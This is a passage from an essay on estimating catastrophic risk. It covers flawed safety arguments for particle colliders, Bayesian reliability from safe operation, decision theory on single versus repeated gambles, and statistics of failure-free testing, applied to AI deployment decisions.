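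Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers as evidence that flaws are common. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. Under a statistical model, it would have been between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal had received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction. It is still a rough guide, since a safety report on a physics experiment may be checked much more closely than an ordinary medical paper.

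"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where an argument can fail: the theory, the model that applies it, and the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one type of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

The paper's main case is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. One influential analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the probability of producing a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the reported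 risk. Barrett and colleagues discuss formal ways to combine such doubts in an AI safety case.

A second team of physicists calculated, under one set of assumptions, that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems, they changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew their judgement about what was acceptable, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Kent writes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe.

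Another flaw went unnoticed until the collider had run for five years. The safety argument relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions and the Earth has survived. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on planets that survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this effect and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

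Ord and colleagues then examine the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which critics feared might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a major safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk that *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites. At that level, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

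If the LHC had destroyed the Earth, it would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the total probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. They conclude that the safety report should not have been the final word, but not that the LHC was dangerous.

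The 0.15% figure is the weakest point in their case, because they admit that nobody knows what it should be. A physicist could reply that most mistakes in a calculation about black holes would not make a planet-destroying black hole at all likely, but that reply is a backup claim that needs its own support.

The LHC analysis gave three arguments for safety, each covering the case where the previous one failed. The first was that any black holes would decay at once. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth or other bodies if they were dangerous. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or similar black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider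 the combination much stronger than any single argument.

Doubt about an estimate of one in a billion is more likely to raise the risk than lower it, because almost any other plausible figure is higher. This reasoning still permits actions that nobody can prove safe, such as dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. When they allow a 90% chance that their own method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in 10 million.

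### What repeated use can reveal

Now suppose that the evidence about a system leaves two possibilities. With belief 0.95 it fails once in a million uses, and with belief 0.05 it fails once in 100. The chance that the first use fails is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 5 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the bad rate.

If 1,000 uses then pass without a failure, the bad rate becomes very hard to believe. A system that fails once in 100 uses has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of such a record, while one that fails once in a million has a 99.9% chance. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, belief in the bad rate falls to

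(0.05 × 0.000043) / (0.05 × 0.000043 + 0.95 × 0.999) ≈ 0.000002

or about 2 in a million. The risk on the next use is then close to one in a million.

If the bad rate is true, people find out through failures. The first one comes after about 100 uses on average, and a failure at that point would raise belief in the bad rate to more than 99%. If the uses happen one after another and the operator stops at the first failure, there is only one failure. If the operator gives the system to 1,000 people at once, there are about ten. Ten failures may be acceptable if each is a wrongly refused refund, but not if each is a death.

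When the first failure is final, nobody can learn this way. A decision-maker faces a risk of 5 in 10,000 on the first use, and trying to collect the 1,000 clean uses would carry a 5.1% chance of catastrophe.

In the opening example, the bound at 95% confidence is about 5% for each of the million uses and for the single event, but an operator could stop after the first death only if the uses are separate.

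Smaller incidents can sometimes provide evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the reasoning behind an estimate also predicts smaller, more common disasters correctly, and aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. This works only if the catastrophe would have the same causes as the smaller incidents.

Repetition doesn't average the doubt away, because every use has the same unknown failure rate. Over a million uses, the system would fail about once if the good rate is true and about 10,000 times if the bad rate is true. The average is about 500 failures, but neither rate would produce close to that many. Doubt about the shared rate therefore acts as a common cause, linking the failures even if the uses would be independent once the rate was known. From the decision-maker's point of view, any two failures have a correlation of about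 0.0095. By the formula for pooled risks, a million uses then average out the risk only as much as about 105 independent uses would.

Pooling across different designs would help more. If 1,000 separately built systems each had an independent 5% chance of having the bad rate, about 50 of them would have it, and the total number of failures would be fairly predictable. A million copies of one AI model share the same rate, so either all of them have the bad rate or none do.

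### Building confidence from safe operation

Safe use also lowers the conservative bound. A single success rules out a failure rate of 100%, and each further success makes other high rates less believable. Bishop and colleagues calculated in 2011 how the worst-case chance of failure falls for an expert who initially claims that the failure rate is at most 0.05%.

| Uses without failure | Bound with 90% initial confidence | With 99% |
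|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The bound never falls below 0.05%, no matter how long the record is, because the expert has not said how likely lower rates are. If the expert in the last column also gave a 50% chance that the system has no faults, the bound after 1,000 uses would be about 0.019%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use this kind of reasoning to decide how fast to expand a fleet of driverless cars. They ask how much longer the fleet can operate before the chance of an accident caused by its software exceeds some limit, and they call this the confidence horizon. In the simplest version, it depends on how long the fleet has operated without accidents and how strongly the assessor initially believed that the software had no dangerous faults.

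To be 95% confident that the fleet will complete as much operation again without an accident, the assessor needs an initial belief of 82%. The required belief rises to 92% for five times as much operation and to about 95% for a hundred times as much, where the past record adds almost nothing. The calculation assumes the worst failure rate that fits the assessor's beliefs. In the 82% case, a fleet with that rate would have had about an even chance of avoiding an accident so far. A much higher rate would probably have caused an accident already, and a much lower one would be less likely to cause one in the future.

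The horizon is an amount of use, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If the horizon is five times past use, two months of use by a fixed fleet support another ten months. If a factory adds cars to the fleet at a constant rate, one year of use supports only about another 17 months. After five years at that constant rate, the horizon is 7.2 years away, but it drops to 5.8 years if production then doubles.

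AI companies can expand much faster than car factories. Suppose 10,000 people test a model for three months without a serious incident, and the company is again confident about five times as much use. If it then releases the model to 100 million similar users, they will reach that limit in just over an hour.

New aircraft types already enter service in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a type of aircraft may make 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. That many test flights could not support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but they might support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six.

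This method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, which is rarely true of AI models. A developer can carry evidence over from an earlier version with good reason to believe that the new one is at least as safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work of this kind on vehicles. The old record can contribute only a limited amount. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts with 80% confidence in a vehicle's safety and sees 200 driving scenarios without a failure in a new setting. These scenarios alone raise confidence to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to only about 89.9%.

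The calculations also assume that failures are independent for a given failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. They also stress that a belief that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. An assessor who has a cautious figure for the next use can't assume that the same reasoning gives the worst case for the next million uses.

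In the 2022 method, a single accident removes all confidence in future operation. The 2022 paper describes this as reasonable for a new vehicle, since an early accident would be a strong warning, and engineers could withdraw the fleet and investigate. Starting with a small fleet limits the danger because ten cars can do much less harm than a million. A small deployment offers less protection against an AI catastrophe that needs only one copy of a model and one successful attempt.

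## What decision theory says about single and repeated gambles

Even if a developer expands a deployment slowly, someone eventually has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to make such a choice. The decision-maker gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and multiplies that number by the outcome's probability. They then add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

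### The break-even probability

Suppose deploying a system brings a benefit B, and a failure with probability p causes a loss L. If not deploying counts as zero, deployment is worthwhile when B − pL is positive, which means

p < B / L

If a failure would also wipe out the benefit, the limit is B / (B + L), which is close to B / L when L is much larger than B.

In the opening example, suppose the yearly benefit is worth ten lives. For the single event that could kill a million people, the break-even probability is 10 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. Each of the million separate uses brings a millionth of the benefit and puts one life at risk, so its break-even probability is 0.00001 / 1, which is also 1 in 100,000. Running n identical uses multiplies both the benefit and the expected loss by n, so repetition alone doesn't change the tolerated failure probability.

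The stakes do change the limit. A million deaths at once might be ten times as bad as a million separate deaths, perhaps because a society could not recover from them. L would then be ten times as large, and the limit would fall to 1 in a million. Some accident limits in other industries include such a penalty for large losses.

The highest acceptable chance of failure also depends on whose losses count. A company that expects to earn $10 billion from a system and has $100 billion to lose breaks even at a 10% chance of failure. If the failure would cost the public $10 trillion and the benefit is still $10 billion, the public breaks even at 0.1%.

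### How much confidence a safety claim needs

A regulator who must accept or reject a safety claim can make two mistakes. Let A be the cost of accepting a false claim, R the cost of rejecting a true one, and q the regulator's degree of belief that the claim is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − q)A is less than qR, or

q > A / (A + R)

A 95% confidence level is right if wrongly accepting the claim is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. For 99.9% to be right, wrongly accepting the claim must be 999 times as bad.

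A depends on how dangerous the system is if the claim is false. Suppose a developer claims that the single event has a probability of 1 in a million. If that is exactly right, deployment causes one expected death and brings a benefit worth ten lives, so R is 9. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, deployment causes 1,000 expected deaths for the same benefit, so A is 990. The regulator then needs 990/999, or 99.1%, confidence in the claim. The table gives the required confidence for other cases.

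| Probability of catastrophe if the claim is false | Benefit worth 10 lives | Benefit worth 100 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.9% | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.1% | 90.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.91% | 99.01% |
| Certain | 99.9991% | 99.990% |

The "none" means that deployment breaks even although the claim is false.

This rule is another form of the break-even rule. At 99.1% confidence, the overall probability of catastrophe, including the regulator's doubt, is about 1 in 100,000. For a single yes-or-no decision, a person who maximises expected utility needs only that overall probability, and can reach it through a low claimed probability, high confidence, or both.

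The million separate uses need the same 99.1% if the operator commits to all of them in advance. But suppose the uses happen one after another, and the operator withdraws the system after the fifth death. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the fifth death comes after about 5,000 uses, and wrongly accepting the system loses about five lives instead of 990. If the claim is true, the chance of five deaths in the year is below 0.4%, so the operator will rarely withdraw a safe system. The required confidence falls to about 35%, entirely because the operator can stop. Even so, few regulators would approve a system they thought was probably unsafe, and the families of the five people who died could fairly object to the experiment.

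### Who should set the level

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

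Jeffrey (1956) replies in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who act on them. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, so a scientist who simply "accepts" that it is safe can't properly advise both the vet and the doctor. On this view, an AI evaluator would report 98% confidence in a safety claim, and a regulator would decide whether 98% was enough.

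Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept even that hypothesis, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

Values can also enter before anyone calculates a probability. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists evaluated one set of liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and got a different tumour count each time. In the last evaluation, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. Classifying all borderline growths as harmless makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while classifying them all as cancerous risks needless costs to industry. Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin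 would not have fully solved the problem, because the higher doses caused visible liver damage.

An AI evaluator faces a similar choice when scoring a model's half-correct answer to a question about making a pathogen. The 98% figure that a regulator sees may already reflect many such choices. Jeffrey's division of labour can still work if evaluators report their borderline cases and how different judgments would change the result. The problem extends beyond statistical tests. Hicks, Magnus and Wright apply inductive risk to any inference whose conclusion could be false even though its premises are true, which includes most of the reasoning in a safety case.

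### One bet or a hundred

Many people feel that a risk they would refuse once becomes acceptable if they can take it many times. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Paul Samuelson (1963) describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

A hundred bets have an average gain of $5,000, and the colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,300. But he could lose as much as $10,000, and Samuelson argues that a person who maximises expected utility can't ignore the size of unlikely losses.

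He proves that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series must also refuse the series. Suppose the colleague has made 99 bets. Whatever he has won or lost, he would refuse another, so a hundred bets are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

The proof assumes that the bets are independent, that the colleague maximises expected utility, and that he would refuse the bet at every level of wealth from $10,000 below his present one to almost $20,000 above it. Samuelson warns that a long series may be worthwhile for someone who would accept the single bet when richer. Refusal across the whole range of wealth is a demanding assumption. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth will accept the bet as long as they have more than $200. Someone whose aversion to risk is the same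 at all levels of wealth, and just strong enough to refuse the bet, would also refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning any sum at all. The economist Matthew Rabin later generalised this criticism, showing that refusing modest bets at every level of wealth implies absurd refusals of large ones.

Samuelson also assumes that the colleague must complete all hundred tosses and can't learn from the early ones whether the coin is biased. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an operator who can learn from early outcomes and stop.

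Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of one hundredth the size, winning $2 or losing $1 each time. The average gain would still be $50, as in the single large bet, but the standard deviation would fall from $150 to $15, whereas a hundred full-sized bets would raise it to $1,500. Insurers similarly reduce each owner's risk by dividing the ships' losses among more owners. Insuring more ships without adding owners increases the total that each owner could lose.

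### Spreading a loss over a population

A government can divide a financial risk among millions of taxpayers. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved in 1970 that, under certain conditions, this makes the cost of bearing a public project's risk fall towards zero, so the government can judge the project by its expected value alone. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes a passage in which they stress that the result comes from distributing the risk of any one investment among many people, not from the government's ability to pool investments.

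For a small gamble with variance s², a person would pay about as²/2 to avoid the uncertainty, where a measures their aversion to risk. If n people share a project with variance σ² equally, each share has variance σ²/n². Together they would pay

n × aσ² / (2n²) = aσ² / (2n)

Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining or losing $1 billion, and each taxpayer's absolute risk aversion, a, is 0.00002 per dollar, a plausible value for someone with $100,000. If a million taxpayers shared the project equally, each would win or lose $1,000, and together they would pay $10 million to avoid the uncertainty. If 100 million taxpayers shared it, each would win or lose $10, and together they would pay only $100,000.

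Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, set out how restrictive the theorem's conditions are. Each person's share must shrink towards zero as the population grows, and the project's returns must be independent of people's other income. The first condition fails for public goods, which each person enjoys in full, and for public harms. If a catastrophe threatens everyone's life, adding people doesn't reduce the danger to anyone. Each person's variance stays at σ², so the total cost of bearing the risk is naσ²/2, which grows with n.

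A global catastrophe would also break the second condition, because people would lose their income and savings just as they suffered its other losses. *Global Environmental Risks* (1998) makes a similar point about rising seas, which affect coastal communities in most countries at the same time.

Arrow and Lind's theorem supports ignoring uncertainty about some financial losses from AI. Their reasoning doesn't apply to a risk of mass death, although a decision-maker could still choose to consider only the expected number of deaths.

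### Risk aversion about lives

Standard expected utility theory can explain why people avoid risks with money, since an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person. This explanation is harder to apply to lives if every life counts equally. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first accident, and would have an even chance of saving three people or no one at the second. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

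The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows this choice. A decision-maker starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For the second accident, the worst outcome is that nobody survives, and the improvement is three lives:

0 + r(0.5) × 3

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility, and the result is 1.5. If r(p) = p², the result is 0.75, so the certain rescue is better. Squaring the probability gives the gamble a value equal to the average outcome of playing it twice independently and keeping the worse result.

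The same function ranks the risky choice higher if the centre must decide a hundred independent cases at once. Always choosing the second accident saves 150 people on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The lower of two independent draws of that total averages about 141.5, well above the 100 people the safe choice is certain to save. A person with these preferences can therefore refuse one gamble and accept a hundred as a package, which is roughly what Samuelson's colleague wanted.

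For the opening example, under the squared function, the single event counts as 2 deaths a year and the million separate uses count as about 1.5. This extra caution only halves the tolerated probability of the single event, because a rare disaster is about twice as likely to occur in at least one of two tries as in one. Lowering that probability a hundredfold with a power function would require r(p) = p¹⁰⁰, and a decision-maker using that function would prefer saving one person for certain to a 98% chance of saving three. A function that was steep only near certainty would combine strong caution about rare disasters with moderate choices elsewhere, but its user would have to defend that particular shape.

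Critics object that Buchak's theory violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes they share. Buchak replies that a person can reasonably care about a gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst outcome is. Under the theory, the right choice also depends on whether someone evaluates gambles one by one or together, which matters for software that makes the same choice many times.

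Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. An AI system might act on behalf of an individual user, or on behalf of a designer or regulator who controls thousands of similar decisions. Her second example is a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out two deaths. For a designer who sets the rule for 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane means about 300 deaths and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes causes more than 250 deaths is about 0.7%. Thoma concludes that a designer who considers the cases together should make the car risk-neutral, so that it minimises expected deaths in each case.

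She doesn't think this settles who the car should act for. Reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk. That might favour letting users choose a setting, or giving a system the most cautious reasonable attitude when nobody knows what its user wants. But a fleet of cautious cars would almost certainly kill more people. A risk-neutral fleet would avoid those deaths, but only by imposing choices that many users would reject in the moment, and it would be unfair to hold those users responsible for the results.

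Thoma's argument for the combined view assumes that the cases are independent. If a hundred rescue attempts all succeed or fail together because of a shared flaw, always choosing the second accident gives an even chance of saving 300 people or none, so the designer again faces a single gamble, with more lives at stake. The same developer could therefore have good reason to make a model risk-neutral about scattered everyday errors while being more cautious about failures that would affect every copy.

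### Unknown probabilities

The gambles so far have had known odds, but a regulator of advanced AI seldom knows the odds. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility for decision-makers who can't settle on a single set of probabilities. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected utility under every set of probabilities they consider possible, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

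Suppose the evidence leaves open any probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 for the event that could kill a million people, and deployment brings a benefit worth ten lives. Deployment has an expected value of 9.9 lives at the low end and −90 at the high end. A regulator following the maxmin rule judges deployment by the −90 and refuses. A regulator who assigned 95% probability to the low figure and 5% to the high one would calculate an expected gain of 4.9 lives and approve.

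Under this rule, doubt about a probability is itself a reason against a gamble, which could justify a separate requirement for confidence. But it is hard to decide which probabilities to consider. If the regulator includes every figure someone can imagine, almost no system will pass. Jeffrey made a related complaint about the statistician Abraham Wald's older rule, which minimises the greatest possible risk. He thought it made sense only if nature was hostile to the experimenter, although he granted that extreme caution was sometimes wise and that nobody had explained when.

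Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is less extreme because evidence can narrow the range of probabilities. It can also favour approving the system. If refusal could leave people exposed to a disease that the system would help to cure, with 200 expected deaths in the worst case, refusal would have the worse minimum expected outcome.

### The value of waiting

Even someone who is risk-neutral and sure of the probabilities may need to be extra cautious about an irreversible choice. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, explains a result that Arrow and Anthony Fisher published in 1974 about clearing a forest. If people will learn more about the forest's value later, keeping it standing has an option value, because they can still clear it then.

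The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication would bring $10 billion in benefits this year. Next year, researchers will learn whether the model is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and brings another $20 billion, and a 10% chance that it causes $150 billion in harm. Without discounting future benefits, publishing now is worth

10 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = $13 billion

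Waiting a year and publishing only if the model is safe has an expected value of 0.9 × $20 billion, or $18 billion. Publishing now has a positive expected value in both years, but waiting is better. Immediate publication would be justified only if this year's benefit exceeded $15 billion, the expected harm that waiting avoids.

If the company keeps the weights and offers the model through a service that it can shut down, it can collect the $10 billion now and avoid the harm next year, for a total of $28 billion. In this example, a recallable release is worth $15 billion more than an irreversible one, even though the model is equally likely to be dangerous in both cases.

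The calculation assumes that researchers will learn the answer whether or not the company publishes. If the danger can be discovered only through use, researchers learn nothing from a complete halt, and a small, recallable release is better. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die before a treatment arrives. French law considers both irreversible harm and the cost of precaution. Under its version of the precautionary principle, quoted in Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), a lack of certainty should not delay measures against large and irreversible damage "at an acceptable cost".

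### Losses without a limit

The right value of L is especially uncertain for the worst catastrophes. Suppose each tenfold increase in the size of a disaster makes it ten times less likely. Disasters that kill about a thousand people then add as much to the expected loss as those that kill about a million or a billion, and if there is no upper limit on size, the expected loss is infinite. If each tenfold increase instead made a disaster a hundred times less likely, the expected loss would be finite.

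The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 how this problem could arise in the economics of climate change. His argument, known as the dismal theorem, concerns how much people today should give up to have a little more to consume in a possible future disaster. In a common model, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) when people consume C, so its value rises without limit as C approaches zero. If Y is the logarithm of C, the expected value of the extra unit is the average of e^(−ηY).

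If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, this average is finite. But people must estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for that uncertainty can give Y a distribution with fatter tails. The probability of a very low Y then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of consumption in such a disaster grows exponentially, so the average becomes infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people should be willing to give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer.

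William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tails are sufficiently fat and the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He argued that societies accept small risks of catastrophe, such as those from asteroids and new technologies, and spend limited sums to reduce them rather than paying any price to remove them.

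If the loss is limited, ordinary expected utility leads to much weaker advice. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, show that expected utility then limits the share of utility a society should sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and that this limit is proportional to the catastrophe's probability. If a catastrophe would reduce utility from 1 to 0 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the society should sacrifice at most 0.01% of its utility to remove the risk.

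Weitzman's best answer was that a limit makes the calculation finite but leaves the result highly sensitive to where the limit is set. The same problem arises with AI. If a system's benefit is worth 10,000 lives and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the break-even probability is 1 in 800,000. Counting another 8 trillion people who might otherwise live in the future lowers it to about 1 in 800 million. Testing cannot settle which figure is right, because the disagreement is about what to value.

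A very small probability can dominate a decision if the possible loss is large enough. If a catastrophe would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it counts as 10,000 expected deaths. People can invent a story in which almost any action carries such a chance, including refusing to build a protective technology. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a fixed level. But risks just below that level still add up over many systems, so a regulator would have to apply the cutoff to a policy's total risk. Requiring evidence of a plausible way for the harm to occur would also exclude many of these stories.

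### Fairness and forgone benefits

Extra caution about catastrophes can conflict with fairness. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) proves that anyone who prefers to distribute risk equally must, in one sense, prefer a more variable death toll. Suppose one of two people will certainly die and the other is safe. Giving each an independent 50% chance of death is fairer and leaves the average toll at one, but it creates a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. Someone who wants to avoid the double loss should prefer the unfair arrangement. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) reports that most of the members of the public who were given a choice of this kind leaned towards avoiding the catastrophe.

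Bernard and colleagues point out that Keeney's proof assumes independent risks. If a single coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has a 50% chance of dying and exactly one death occurs. In that case, fairness and catastrophe avoidance are compatible.

The conflict is also tiny when each person's risk is small. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, the variance of the death toll is 0.999999. Unfairly concentrating the same expected toll on 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk, lowers the variance only to 0.999. The single event in the opening example has a variance of about a million, although each person's risk is also one in a million. So for AI systems with many users, reducing correlation does far more to prevent catastrophe than distributing risk unfairly. Fairness still matters in a staged release, where the first users bear most of the danger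 and later users benefit from what developers learn.

A more practical objection to requiring high confidence is that people lose the benefits of safe systems that are delayed or rejected. If a false claim would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, raising the number of lives the system would save from 10 to 100 lowers the required confidence from 99.1% to 90.1%. A system that could save 1,000 lives would break even with no confidence in the claim. A regulator who considers only the catastrophe will reject some systems that would, on average, save more lives than they take.

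But rejecting a system this year usually means postponing its benefits, while a catastrophe may be permanent. If another year of testing could settle whether the claim is true, the regulator should compare the loss of about one year's benefits with the harm that better evidence might prevent. However, a developer that holds back a model for a year gives up those benefits and may gain little safety if another company releases an equally dangerous one in the meantime.

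## What failure-free testing can show

Delaying a system another year for testing is worthwhile only if the tests can settle whether the safety claim is true. When a system passes every test, a short calculation gives the strongest claim the results can support.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is

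(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

To claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to α. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1/α) / p

For 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n.

| Claimed limit | Clean trials for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.9% |
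|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 690,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 69 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% cuts the permitted doubt, α, fiftyfold but takes only 2.3 times as many failure-free trials, because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of α. Each tenfold cut in the limit on the failure probability, p, takes ten times as many trials. For example, showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million takes 3 million failure-free trials. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases that number to 6.9 million, while keeping it at 95% and lowering the limit to one in a hundred million increases the number to 300 million.

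Stricter tests also reject more good systems. To have a 90% chance of passing a test for 95% confidence, a system must be about 28 times safer than the claimed limit. For 99.9% confidence, it must be about 66 times safer. A tester who expects a few failures can plan a longer test, but only if the harm is mild enough to allow during testing. One failure in 4.7/p trials, or two in 6.3/p, still supports the claim at 95% confidence.

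The formula accounts only for chance variation in which trials are sampled. Suppose a regulator treats the test's confidence level as a degree of belief, but sees a 5% chance that the trials differ from real use in a way that makes them worthless. If the regulator cautiously assumes that the claim is false in that case, the total doubt after a 95% test is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. A 99.9% test lowers it to 5.1%. More trials of the same kind can't bring it below 5%, so when trials are easy to run, the main difficulty is making them representative.

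For a one-shot risk, the question is whether the system will get through its whole deployment without a single failure. Suppose a tester starts by thinking every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m uses are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If a system will be used as many times as it was tested without failure, the chance of a failure-free deployment is about a half. After a million clean test conversations, the chance of a billion clean ones in deployment is only about 1 in 1,000. To be 95% sure of a clean deployment, the tester would need 19 times as many clean trials as there will be uses. A strong initial belief that the system has no dangerous faults would reduce the number of trials needed, as in the confidence-horizon calculation for driverless cars.

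### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten.

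They also examined whether engineers could demonstrate the required reliability by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs they analysed, the equivalent figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

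Testing faster than real time helps when a system rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 16 days. A flight control system already receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing gains nothing. Language models are easier to test quickly because a developer can run many copies in parallel. But a tester must also decide whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than producing it. If graders notice only half the failures, the tester needs twice as many trials.

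Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that requirements for critical software were often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers did not usually demonstrate rigorously that they had met them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, later called the reliability levels that anyone could claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, although it notes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

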